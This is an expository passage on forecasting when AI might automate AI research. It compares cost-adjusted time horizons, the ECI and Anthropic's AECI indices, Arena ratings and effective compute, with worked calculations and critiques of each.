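Companies might also use AI on tasks longer than its 50% horizon by trying repeatedly, if attempts are cheap. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1 ÷ p attempts on average. An AI whose attempts each cost 3% of what a person would charge for the task is therefore cheaper as long as p is above 3%. On METR's curve with a β of 1, that covers tasks up to 32 times as long as the 50% horizon. But if the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon, the limit is five times the horizon, and making AI ten times cheaper raises it only to about eight.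 Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and that recognising a success costs nothing.

### Measures that include the cost

Tom Cunningham's *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a survey published by METR (2026), compares ways to account for spending. It starts with two curves, one for an AI and one for people, that show the score reached at each level of spending. The measures below use different parts of those curves.

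| Measure | What the evaluator fixes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | the AI's spending | the AI's score |
| Cost of a fixed score | the score | the least the AI must spend |
| Time horizon | the AI's spending on each task | length of task in human time |
| Relative cost | the score | human cost divided by AI cost |
| Expenditure horizon | equal budgets for AI and people | the largest budget at which AI does at least as well |

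According to the survey, a time horizon is easier to interpret when the AI has the same budget as a person. A forecaster could also set the AI's budget at a fixed share of human cost, say 10%. The horizon would then show the longest tasks on which AI saves a company at least 90% per attempt, and a rise in AI's cost relative to human cost could not explain its trend.

The expenditure horizon is useful when AI does better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. In July 2026, METR (2026) tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Based on interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. AI agents then tried to improve on a record from March 2026.

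After runs costing more than $10,000, the agents' expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,000, so anyone with a larger budget would have got more from spending it all on people. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested them, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks its setup was inefficient. The 3% figure counts only tokens, so it may greatly understate the cost of research that needs many experiments.

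An expenditure horizon also has a natural threshold, the point at which AI does better than people at every budget and the two curves no longer cross. METR writes that if this held across the work of leading AI companies, AI R&D would be automated by many definitions. But the measure can't yet be used to extrapolate a date because it has no long series of past values, and it works only for problems with a numerical score and fairly steady progress.

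### One horizon, three dates

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates five- to tenfold. The rate varies between tests. The cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. For one set of competition mathematics problems, *The Price of Progress* cites an estimate of only about threefold a year.

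If AI can do a job but costs too much, the additional wait is:

extra years = ln(cost at first success ÷ affordable cost) ÷ ln(yearly fall in price)

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a 40-hour horizon doubles every 3.6 months and reaches a working year in July 2028, and that companies spend whatever is necessary. At $150 an hour, a person would cost about $300,000 for that year.

The table compares two assumptions about AI's costs. The first, in line with the reply to Ord, is that an attempt always costs 3% as much as a person. The second, closer to Ord's view, is that an attempt costs as much as a person today and that the hourly cost then rises with the square root of the horizon, a rate invented for this example. Both assume that half of the attempts fail and that the price of a given ability falls 13-fold a year once AI has reached it.

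| Budget | AI at a constant 3% of human cost | AI at human cost now, with rising hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Growing as needed | July 2028 | July 2028 |
| Human cost per success | July 2028 | August 2029 |
| Today's cost of a 40-hour attempt | February 2030 | November 2030 |

Under the first assumption, waiting for cost parity adds no time, because a success costs about $18,000 when AI first reaches the threshold. Under the second, a success initially costs 14 times as much as the human researcher, so waiting for parity adds about a year.

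Holding the budget fixed delays the extrapolated dates even when AI is cheap. Under the first assumption, a 40-hour attempt costs $180 today, and a year-long attempt would cost about $9,000 in July 2028. The cost of the year-long attempt would take another year and a half to fall to $180. With the budget fixed at $180, the horizon would double about every 6.8 months instead of every 3.6.

The dates also depend on how fast prices fall. If prices fall fivefold a year instead of 13-fold, parity under the second assumption moves from August 2029 to March 2030. Even fivefold may be optimistic for research, because these estimates come mostly from short benchmark questions, and answering those more cheaply doesn't make experiments cheaper.

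### From one success to many copies

A company needs many copies of an AI to automate its research, so the cost of each copy matters even if the company would pay any price for the first. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Under the Automated Coder test, the AI may use 5% of a company's computing power, which would be about $2 billion a year at that rate.

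$2 billion pays for about 110,000 year-long projects at $18,000 per success, but only about 470 at 14 times the cost of a human researcher. That is too few to replace the technical staff of a company with thousands of employees. An AI could therefore show that it can do a year-long research project in 2028 and still not pass the Automated Coder test, even if the project consisted entirely of coding.

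Computing capacity will also grow in the meantime. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. At the 4.6-fold rate, a company whose capacity grew as fast as the total could run ten times as many copies after about 18 months, even if the models became no more efficient. Multiplying this growth by the 13-fold fall in price would count better hardware twice, since it contributes to both.

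Companies may run an AI on their most valuable problems while it still costs several times as much as a person, because top researchers are scarce and a company can use one good idea in every later model.

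## Composite benchmark indices

METR estimates time horizons from its own set of tasks, and has struggled to find tasks long enough to test the best models. An index can combine dozens of benchmarks and add harder ones as models master the old ones. But an index score isn't measured in human working time, so it's even harder to infer from it when AI could do a researcher's job.

### One scale from many tests

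The ECI uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. α is larger when the questions are about equally hard, so scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a shorter range of ability than they do with a mixture of easy and hard questions.

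A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so the average model had scores on only seven or eight of them. Models with scores on both old and new benchmarks make it possible to place them all on one scale.

Suppose α is 1 for both an easy benchmark and a hard one. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and a newer one scores 88%, which puts the newer model two units higher. On the hard benchmark, the newer model scores 12% and the latest model scores 50%, another gap of two units. The latest model is therefore four units above the old one, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

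If α were 2 for the hard benchmark, its gap would shrink to one unit and the total to three. The fit can compare the steepness of two benchmarks only if at least two models of different ability have middling scores on both. Such models are scarce at the top of the scale, where a forecast begins. The paper's researchers suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them.

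The scores alone can't determine the scale's zero or unit size. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every α. The paper fixes the zero and unit size by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points.

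Equal points require both the shared curve shape that Lewis questions and that one number can describe a model's ability. The paper reports exceptions to the second assumption. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. AI research depends much more on coding than on interpreting images, so two models with equal scores may not be equally useful for it.

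The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. If Epoch AI divided one benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would give it twice the weight, even though no model's answers had changed.

The index's fit uses no release dates or computing power figures, yet the leading models' abilities rose in a nearly straight line over time. The index's designers didn't choose the scale to make the trend straight, so the straightness is some evidence that the trend can be extended.

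### The Rosetta Stone forecast

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that the leading models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). This is about 13 ECI points, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the trend three years from late 2025 put the leading models at about 4.4 units, or 192 ECI points, by October 2028.

To interpret that figure, the researchers compared their ability scores with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both and checked it on the rest:

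horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The line explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks usually explained less, with a median of 62% among the 18 with enough data.

The paper converts its October 2028 forecast into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The ends of that interval match the formula only if a week means all 168 hours. A working month has 167 hours, so 17 of these weeks equal about 17 months of full-time work, not four. Entering 4.4 units into the formula gives a shorter horizon of about 1,900 hours, just under a working year.

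A forecaster who uses a one-year threshold would therefore expect models to reach it around autumn 2028. Extending METR's horizons directly gives a similar date, July 2028, but the agreement is not independent confirmation, because the conversion also relies on METR's data.

In the paper's test of its method on past data, a straight line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, that same September. Every model that later advanced the paper's frontier was a reasoning model.

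### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI later found that the best ECI score had grown 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. If the current pace is 15 points a year, the earlier one was about 8. The Rosetta Stone paper had found almost the same acceleration in its own data, from about 8 to 16 ECI points a year when converted. At 8 points a year, a gain of 37 points takes more than four and a half years, while at 15 it takes about two and a half.

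Methods for detecting a break in such a series can easily report one that isn't there. The paper tested its method on simulated data. When every model's progress doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. The paper recommends treating a detection as a reason to look for other evidence.

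Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examines the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and compared how well the curves predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date.

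Three of the four measures had accelerated. A pair of straight lines predicted them best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that never stop accelerating did nearly as well, so the data can't show whether the pace changed once or is still increasing. A forecaster who extends the ECI at 15 points a year assumes that the pace changed once.

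WeirdML, a test fairly close to AI research, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests the test's conditions may explain this, since a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Companies have not focused their recent training on that kind of work. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change harder to detect.

The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Lewis's *General capability* points out that people design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the ECI and time horizons could share a distortion that makes both seem to accelerate in 2024.

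### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Anthropic's AECI includes models that the company hasn't released. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanation of the method. Anthropic combines these results with Epoch AI's public data, but few scores link the two sets, so an AECI point is not necessarily the same size as an ECI point.

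METR compared the growth of the AECI since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate, 1.9 times the earlier pace, implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how the estimate depended on the analysis:

| Analysis | New pace ÷ earlier pace |
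|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's main analysis. Other reasonable choices extend the lower end to 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration. Overall, METR was more cautious than the interval suggests and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

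Forecasters must choose whether to treat a large improvement as a one-time jump or as a faster trend. Suppose a company's score normally rises by 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 9. The score rises by 24 points that year, so a line from the first result to the last is 1.6 times as steep as before. If nothing else has changed, the score will rise by only 15 points the next year. A forecaster who extends the steeper line will predict a date that is too early.

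Anthropic's results may contain a jump of this kind. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could have argued for a single step at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change of pace before or after. The unreleased models in METR's report make that argument hard to defend, and adding recent internal results raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Progress may have both jumped and accelerated. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. METR's trend rises by 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. At 1.63 times that pace, dprkay's alternative would rise by about 25 points a year.

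The choice of which companies' models to include also matters. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration reflects that underestimate rather than faster progress.

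Anthropic may also have sped up later than its competitors. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist split the public ECI results by company after METR published its report. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, and because its models led the field at the time, the whole frontier appeared to speed up. Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company accelerated once, so the two speedups were not successive doublings of the frontier's pace.

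If Anthropic was only catching up with the frontier, its speed-up could be the delayed effect of the training methods behind reasoning models, although METR tentatively attributes most of it to AI's help with research. Whatever the cause, a date for the first automated researcher at any company depends on the pace of the overall frontier. Multiplying the frontier's 15 points a year by 1.9 would count the acceleration of 2024 twice if Anthropic's speed-up was only catch-up.

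### Borrowing a threshold

No ECI or AECI score marks the point at which AI can do research without people. Two models with the same score may not be equally close to that point, as the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own work suggests.

A forecaster can instead convert a time-horizon threshold into an ECI score. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. The formula in the Rosetta Stone paper gives about 4.5 points per doubling.

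Suppose the threshold is a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year, and the starting horizon is the 12 hours that METR estimated in early 2026. The calculation is:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 12) ≈ 7.4 doublings

7.4 doublings × 5 points ≈ 37 points

The remaining distance would be about one and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is about 24 points. The table applies METR's different estimates of the acceleration to a starting pace of 15 points a year. It assumes that AECI and ECI points are the same size, which nobody has shown.

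| Pace relative to 15 points a year | Points per year | Wait for 37 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no acceleration) | 15 | 2.5 years |
| 1.1 (lowest alternative) | 16.5 | 2.2 years |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 21 | 1.8 years |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | about 29 | 1.3 years |
| 2.9 (highest alternative) | about 44 | 0.8 years |

If the extrapolation starts in early March 2026, the projected date is August 2028 at 15 points a year and June 2027 at 29 points a year. If it starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, about 28 points remain, and the projected dates become October 2028 and November 2027, respectively. The later start delays the faster forecast by five months, which means the horizon grew more slowly between March and November than the faster pace implied.

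The ECI score that corresponds to the borrowed threshold is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both score about 150, but METR measured their horizons at 289 and 137 minutes, respectively, on its original tasks. Adding 5 points for each doubling of the horizon up to a working year puts the threshold at about 193 starting from Opus 4.5 and 199 starting from GPT-5. The Rosetta Stone formula puts it at 192. If scores grow by 15 points a year from the 161 that Lifland and colleagues gave for the leading models in August 2026, they reach 192 in September 2028 and 199 in February 2029.

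### Do five points still equal a doubling?

The number of ECI points per doubling of time horizon varies widely depending on which models are compared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes and an ECI score of about 142. From there, ECI rose 6.9 points per doubling to GPT-5, but only 3.6 to Opus 4.5. At those rates, the 7.4 doublings equal 51 or 27 points, which would take 3.4 or 1.8 years at 15 points a year. The newer tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 narrow the gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 but don't remove it.

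Comparing the average rates at which the time horizon and the ECI rise avoids relying on individual models. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the ECI rises by 15 points a year, each doubling corresponds to 4.5 ECI points, close to the original rule. With METR's faster estimate for models released since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, each doubling corresponds to 3.7 points.

The relationship between the ECI and METR's horizon may have changed in 2024. Epoch AI found that the ECI accelerated by 90% that year, but METR's horizon by only 40%. If both figures are right, each doubling of the horizon afterwards corresponded to about a third more ECI points than before (1.9 ÷ 1.4). The Rosetta Stone paper found a smaller change because it compared its own estimate of a 95% acceleration with a fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to four, which is a 75% acceleration.

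The rule fits METR's figure for Anthropic least well. If 5 points equal a doubling and the index rises by 29 points a year, the horizon should double about every two months. Starting from 12 hours in early March 2026, it would have exceeded 200 hours by METR's November update, but the reported horizon was about 40 hours. A pace of 15 points a year gives a much closer prediction of about 52 hours.

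The mismatch may be partly due to differences in the models measured, since the AECI includes unreleased ones and the 40-hour figure comes from models such as GPT-6 Astra. Even the lower end of METR's confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate, 5.3 hours, would have grown to about 90 hours at the faster pace, so uncertainty about that estimate doesn't explain the mismatch. AI may also be improving quickly on Anthropic's internal benchmarks without a matching increase in the length of the METR tasks it can finish.

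If AECI scores rise by 29 points a year and horizons double every 3.6 months, each doubling corresponds to 8.7 AECI points. The 7.4 doublings then require 64 points instead of 37, and the wait is 2.2 years instead of 1.3.

This correction gives the same wait as extrapolating the time horizon directly, since 7.4 doublings at 3.6 months each also take 2.2 years. Faster growth in the index brings the date forward only if the number of index points per time-horizon doubling stays fixed. If the forecaster recalculates that number from the latest pace of both measures, the index cancels out of the calculation.

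When METR's tasks are too short to measure a model's time horizon reliably, a forecaster can estimate it from the model's index score instead. This works only while the older conversion from index scores to time horizons remains accurate, which becomes harder to check as time horizons become harder to measure.

Horizons derived from index scores can also be far too long for ordinary research work. Naam found that extrapolated METR-style horizons, converted from ECI scores, were 33 to 41 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google, a gap of 5.0 to 5.4 doublings. If a forecaster wants the one-year threshold to refer to work inside these companies, it rises by 25 to 27 points at 5 points per doubling. This delays the extrapolated date by about 1.7 years if scores rise 15 points a year.

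## Arena ratings from crowdsourced votes

An arena's users write the questions, so it doesn't need the steady supply of harder benchmarks that an index does. The best-known arena is Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena. Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on its text leaderboard of 22 November, using 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points.

### From votes to ratings

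Visitors vote between two anonymous answers to their own request. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts only if the visitor casts it before the site reveals the models' names.

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each AI has a strength s, and the odds that A beats B are s_A ÷ s_B. A rating R is 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant, so:

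chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

Arena ratings are the values that best fit the recorded votes. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. Gemini 4 Carbon is 24 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, so it should win about 53% of the votes between them.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would leave Gemini 4 Carbon with 527 and Opus 4.6 with 503, and the prediction would still be 53%. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call the choice of 400 and 1,000 "purely cosmetic" in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

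An arena's operator therefore has to choose a reference point for its scale. LMArena fixed an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points for the charts in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. The Basque-language arena in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) instead centres its scores on the average model.

Arena ratings form an interval scale with no true zero. None of the 427 entries is a person, so the ratings don't measure how far any model is from a human researcher.

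### A rate of rise without a threshold

Gemini 3 Pro joined the leaderboard in November 2025 and was in 24th place a year later. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists 1,488 points for 22nd place and 1,484 for 26th, so Gemini 3 Pro had about 1,486. The best rating had therefore risen by about 40 points in a year.

Starting one month earlier, in October 2025, gives a much faster rate of about 70 points a year. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* then had Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place with 1,451 points. This rate is less reliable because it compares scores from two separate fits.

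The rise has also been uneven. The top score was 1,509 at the beginning of August 2026 and still 1,509 in late September, according to *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (IT之家 and 杨, 2026). Four days later, Gemini 4 Argon raised it to 1,525.

A forecaster who settles on a rate still has to choose a threshold. The table shows how long it would take a new model to win a given share of votes against Gemini 4 Carbon.

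| Share of votes won | Lead needed | Wait at 40 points a year | Wait at 70 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 100 points | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 75% | 191 points | 4.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 90% | 382 points | 9.5 years | 5.5 years |

The votes are not evidence that any of these rows corresponds to automated research. Most visitors ask for things that today's models already do well, so a model that could do a researcher's whole job might win only 55% of votes. A model could also win 90% by explaining things more clearly and still be unable to run an experiment.

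### What voters can judge

Arena presents its text leaderboard as a guide to which model is best at "everyday chat". Its voters include researchers, developers, students and other members of the public. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), expert-level requests made up 5.5% of the total when Arena began labelling them in November 2025. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, rather than how well models perform on long and consequential tasks.

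Voters often can't check what they read. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer attributed invented words to Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells human evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in this result. People can also reasonably disagree about two similar answers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, defended the quality of the votes with its own analysis, but the models of that time probably made mistakes that were easier to spot.

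If voters can't recognise better answers, ratings will stop rising even while AI improves. Suppose voters can identify the better answer to one request in five and guess on the rest. Even a perfect AI would then win only 60% of votes against today's leader (20% plus half of the remaining 80%). A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 rating points, so even a perfect AI would never reach a threshold 100 points above the leader.

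Recent ratings are consistent with such a limit. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the Arena in February 2026, had 1,503 points in November, while the new Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502. A forecaster using only Anthropic's text ratings would conclude that the company had made no progress in nine months. Over roughly the same period, the longest time horizon METR reported rose from about 12 hours to about 40.

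The ranking also changes with the kind of work. 杨 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads Arena's agent index, which covers tasks that require tools. Gemini 4 Argon, second on the text leaderboard, is 11th on that index.

### Ratings and style

A longer or more attractively formatted answer can win votes without being more accurate. Arena tries to remove this effect by adding style terms to the Bradley–Terry fit. In 2025 these terms covered length and formatting. LMArena found that the terms' estimated effects were fairly stable over time, which is some evidence against the idea that ratings rose because voters came to like formatting more. Models could still have become more charming or confident in ways that length and formatting don't capture.

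Meta's Llama 4 Maverick shows how large the effect of style can be. According to Surge AI, Meta tuned one version specifically for the leaderboard. When asked for the time, it gave a long reply full of bullet points, bold text and emojis. In example results published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, an experimental version of Maverick is 12 points behind OpenAI's o3, so it should win 48% of the votes between them. On the November 2026 leaderboard, o3 is 119th and the released version of Maverick is 260th.

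### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the reply

Companies can also test unreleased models in the arena under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. A company that publishes only the best result from 27 equally good variants will typically report a score that is, by chance, about two standard errors too high, which is roughly the 95% margin of error. That margin was 6 points for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, after almost 18,000 votes, but it can be several times larger for a model with few votes.

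Singh and colleagues also found that the arena showed closed models to voters more often than open models, and removed fewer of the closed ones. The companies that made the closed models therefore received more data about what voters ask and prefer. Training on such data improved a model's results on ArenaHard, a related test, by up to 112%.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It points out that ArenaHard uses an AI to grade answers to 500 fixed requests, so the 112% figure doesn't describe a gain in arena rating. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It also says that the arena shows the best models more often so that visitors get better answers, and that every company may test as many variants as capacity allows.

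The reply's argument about luck is convincing. At 40 points a year, 11 points is about three months of progress, and a constant bonus of that size wouldn't change the trend's slope. LMArena later began marking scores from private tests as preliminary until enough new votes had come in, and gave less weight to frequent pairings.

The reply is less convincing about training for the arena. LMArena argues that any sizeable gain must come from a substantial improvement in the model, but the gap between the two versions of Maverick suggests that the improvement can consist largely of pleasing voters. If companies put more effort into pleasing voters each year, the trend in ratings will become steeper without a matching gain in research ability.

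### Changing requests and opponents

Extrapolating a trend in ratings also assumes that the votes test roughly the same abilities each year. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests between two models. These chats contain more coding and longer, harder requests. Arena also had to correct for two new biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

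An earlier change in format moved ratings even though the models stayed the same. In 2025, LMArena let visitors continue a conversation after voting, with a new pair of models receiving the previous winner's answer as context. Including these later votes lowered the scores of all Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Gemini models did better when the earlier answers came from other Gemini models, so a rating can depend on which opponents a model is paired with.

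Anchoring Mixtral at 1,114 keeps all the ratings from drifting up or down together, but the other models' leads over Mixtral can still change when visitors ask for different things.

### Forecasts that use arena ratings

Few published forecasts extrapolate arena ratings, and none seems to give a date for automated AI research. The closest is *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which fits a straight line to the leading models' ratings over time, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores.

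When tested on 38 existing models, with predictions based only on earlier data, the method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for leading models, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. Replacing the arena rating with one based on combined benchmark results reduced the error slightly, to 8.2 points, but arena ratings were available for more of the leading models.

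In February 2025, they forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by January 2026. They also expected AI to match the expert baseline on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research engineering tasks, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

Even a correct RE-Bench forecast wouldn't show when an Automated Coder will arrive, because a model could do well on prepared tasks without being able to replace a company's engineers. The forecast also relied on only eight models' RE-Bench scores and made no allowance for reasoning models, which Pimpale and colleagues thought might improve faster than predicted. They advise reading any future rating as a comparison with early-2025 models, since all the competing models may have changed by then.

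### Possible repairs

A forecaster can use a fitted conversion like theirs to translate a threshold from another unit into arena points. In the year to November 2026, the best arena rating rose by about 41 points while the longest time horizon doubled about three times, which is roughly 14 points per doubling. A one-year horizon is 5.6 doublings beyond 40 hours, or about 77 points. At the same pace, the best rating would take until October 2028 to rise that much. But the arena points cancel out of this calculation, as index points do when a forecaster recalculates the conversion, so the date comes entirely from the growth of the horizon.

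The conversion also fails for individual models. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is more than three times as long as Claude Opus 4.6's, but its rating is at least ten points lower. GPT-6 Astra is outside the top 15, so its rating is at most 1,493.

Another fix would be to enter a human expert as an anonymous contestant, which would put a person on the rating scale. The arena would have to delay the AI's answers so that speed didn't reveal which contestant was human. If the expert's rating were 1,400, Gemini 4 Carbon's 127-point lead would mean that voters preferred its answers to the expert's about two-thirds of the time. But AI could beat the expert at answering everyday questions long before it could run a research project.

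Expert voters and research tasks would make the votes more relevant. Arena's leaderboard for expert-level requests is a step in this direction, and Arena reports that this leaderboard separates models more sharply. The agent index covers longer work but has no long, consistent record to extrapolate. Arena changed how it scores two of the index's components in autumn 2026, and Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) records that Arena did not anchor agent scores to a fixed set of models until 18 November. Neither leaderboard includes human contestants.

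Combining these fixes could produce a real threshold. The test for a Superhuman AI Researcher is already a choice between AI systems and a team of the best human researchers. Research leaders could compare finished projects from both without knowing which was which. AI would reach the threshold when its rating overtook the human team's.

Such an arena would need many projects. With 100 pairs, the margin of error around an even result would be about 10 percentage points, or 70 rating points. Each pair could take months to finish, and the judges might need months more to find out whether a result held up. By then, companies would have released newer models.

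## Effective compute

Effective compute measures what goes into making AI models, whereas time horizons, index scores and arena ratings measure what the models can do. A forecaster who uses it estimates how much more computing power automated research would require, how much better the methods would have to be, and how quickly companies will obtain both.

### Adding two growth rates

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts both algorithms and training data as software.

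Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition:

log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀(training compute) + log₁₀(efficiency gain)

Growth rates measured in orders of magnitude can therefore be added. If training compute and efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, or tenfold.

Because effective compute measures inputs, a forecaster can work out how a shortage of chips, electricity or money would change the date. The table assumes that automated research requires five more orders of magnitude.

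| Assumption | Training compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 years |
| Growth in training compute halves | 0.25 | 0.5 | 6.7 years |
| Both growth rates halve | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10 years |

The last row could follow from the same shortage, since researchers need computing power to test new methods.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

The best-known forecast in this unit is *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It begins with the period from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, when training compute grew by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (3,000- to 10,000-fold). Aschenbrenner adds one or two more for better algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6.

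Aschenbrenner illustrates what this growth achieved by comparing GPT-2, which could barely string a few plausible sentences together, to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil, and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student.

Training compute for leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year for about 15 years, and studies of image recognition and language models suggested that gains from better algorithms had grown at a similar rate. Aschenbrenner extended both trends to the end of 2027. He expected two or perhaps three more orders of magnitude from training compute and about two from algorithms. His best guess for the total was about five, within a range of three to six.

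Aschenbrenner also expected gains from "unhobbling", or removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it reason step by step or use tools. On an early set of METR's tasks, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%. The version OpenAI released scored 20%, and later training and better software around the model raised the score to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner left such gains out of his count of effective compute because they are hard to convert into compute, but his forecast relied on them to turn chatbots into agents that could work like remote colleagues.

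Aschenbrenner reasoned that if five orders of magnitude of effective compute had taken AI from preschool to high school level, another five might take it to expert level. He therefore called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

The rates allow a somewhat later date. At one order of magnitude a year, a jump as large as the last one takes 4.5 to 6 years. A jump that began with GPT-4's release in March 2023 would end between September 2027 and March 2029.

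Situational Awareness predicts that effective compute will grow by about ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s and much more slowly after the early 2030s. Aschenbrenner expects the slowdown because a company can go from spending millions of dollars on a training cluster to spending hundreds of billions only once, and after that its budget can grow little faster than the economy. Chip designers can likewise specialise their chips for AI only once.

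A slowdown of this kind makes the date very sensitive to the threshold. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, and by a quarter of an order of magnitude a year after that. It would grow by four orders of magnitude by the end of 2030, but a threshold of six orders of magnitude would not be reached until the end of 2038.

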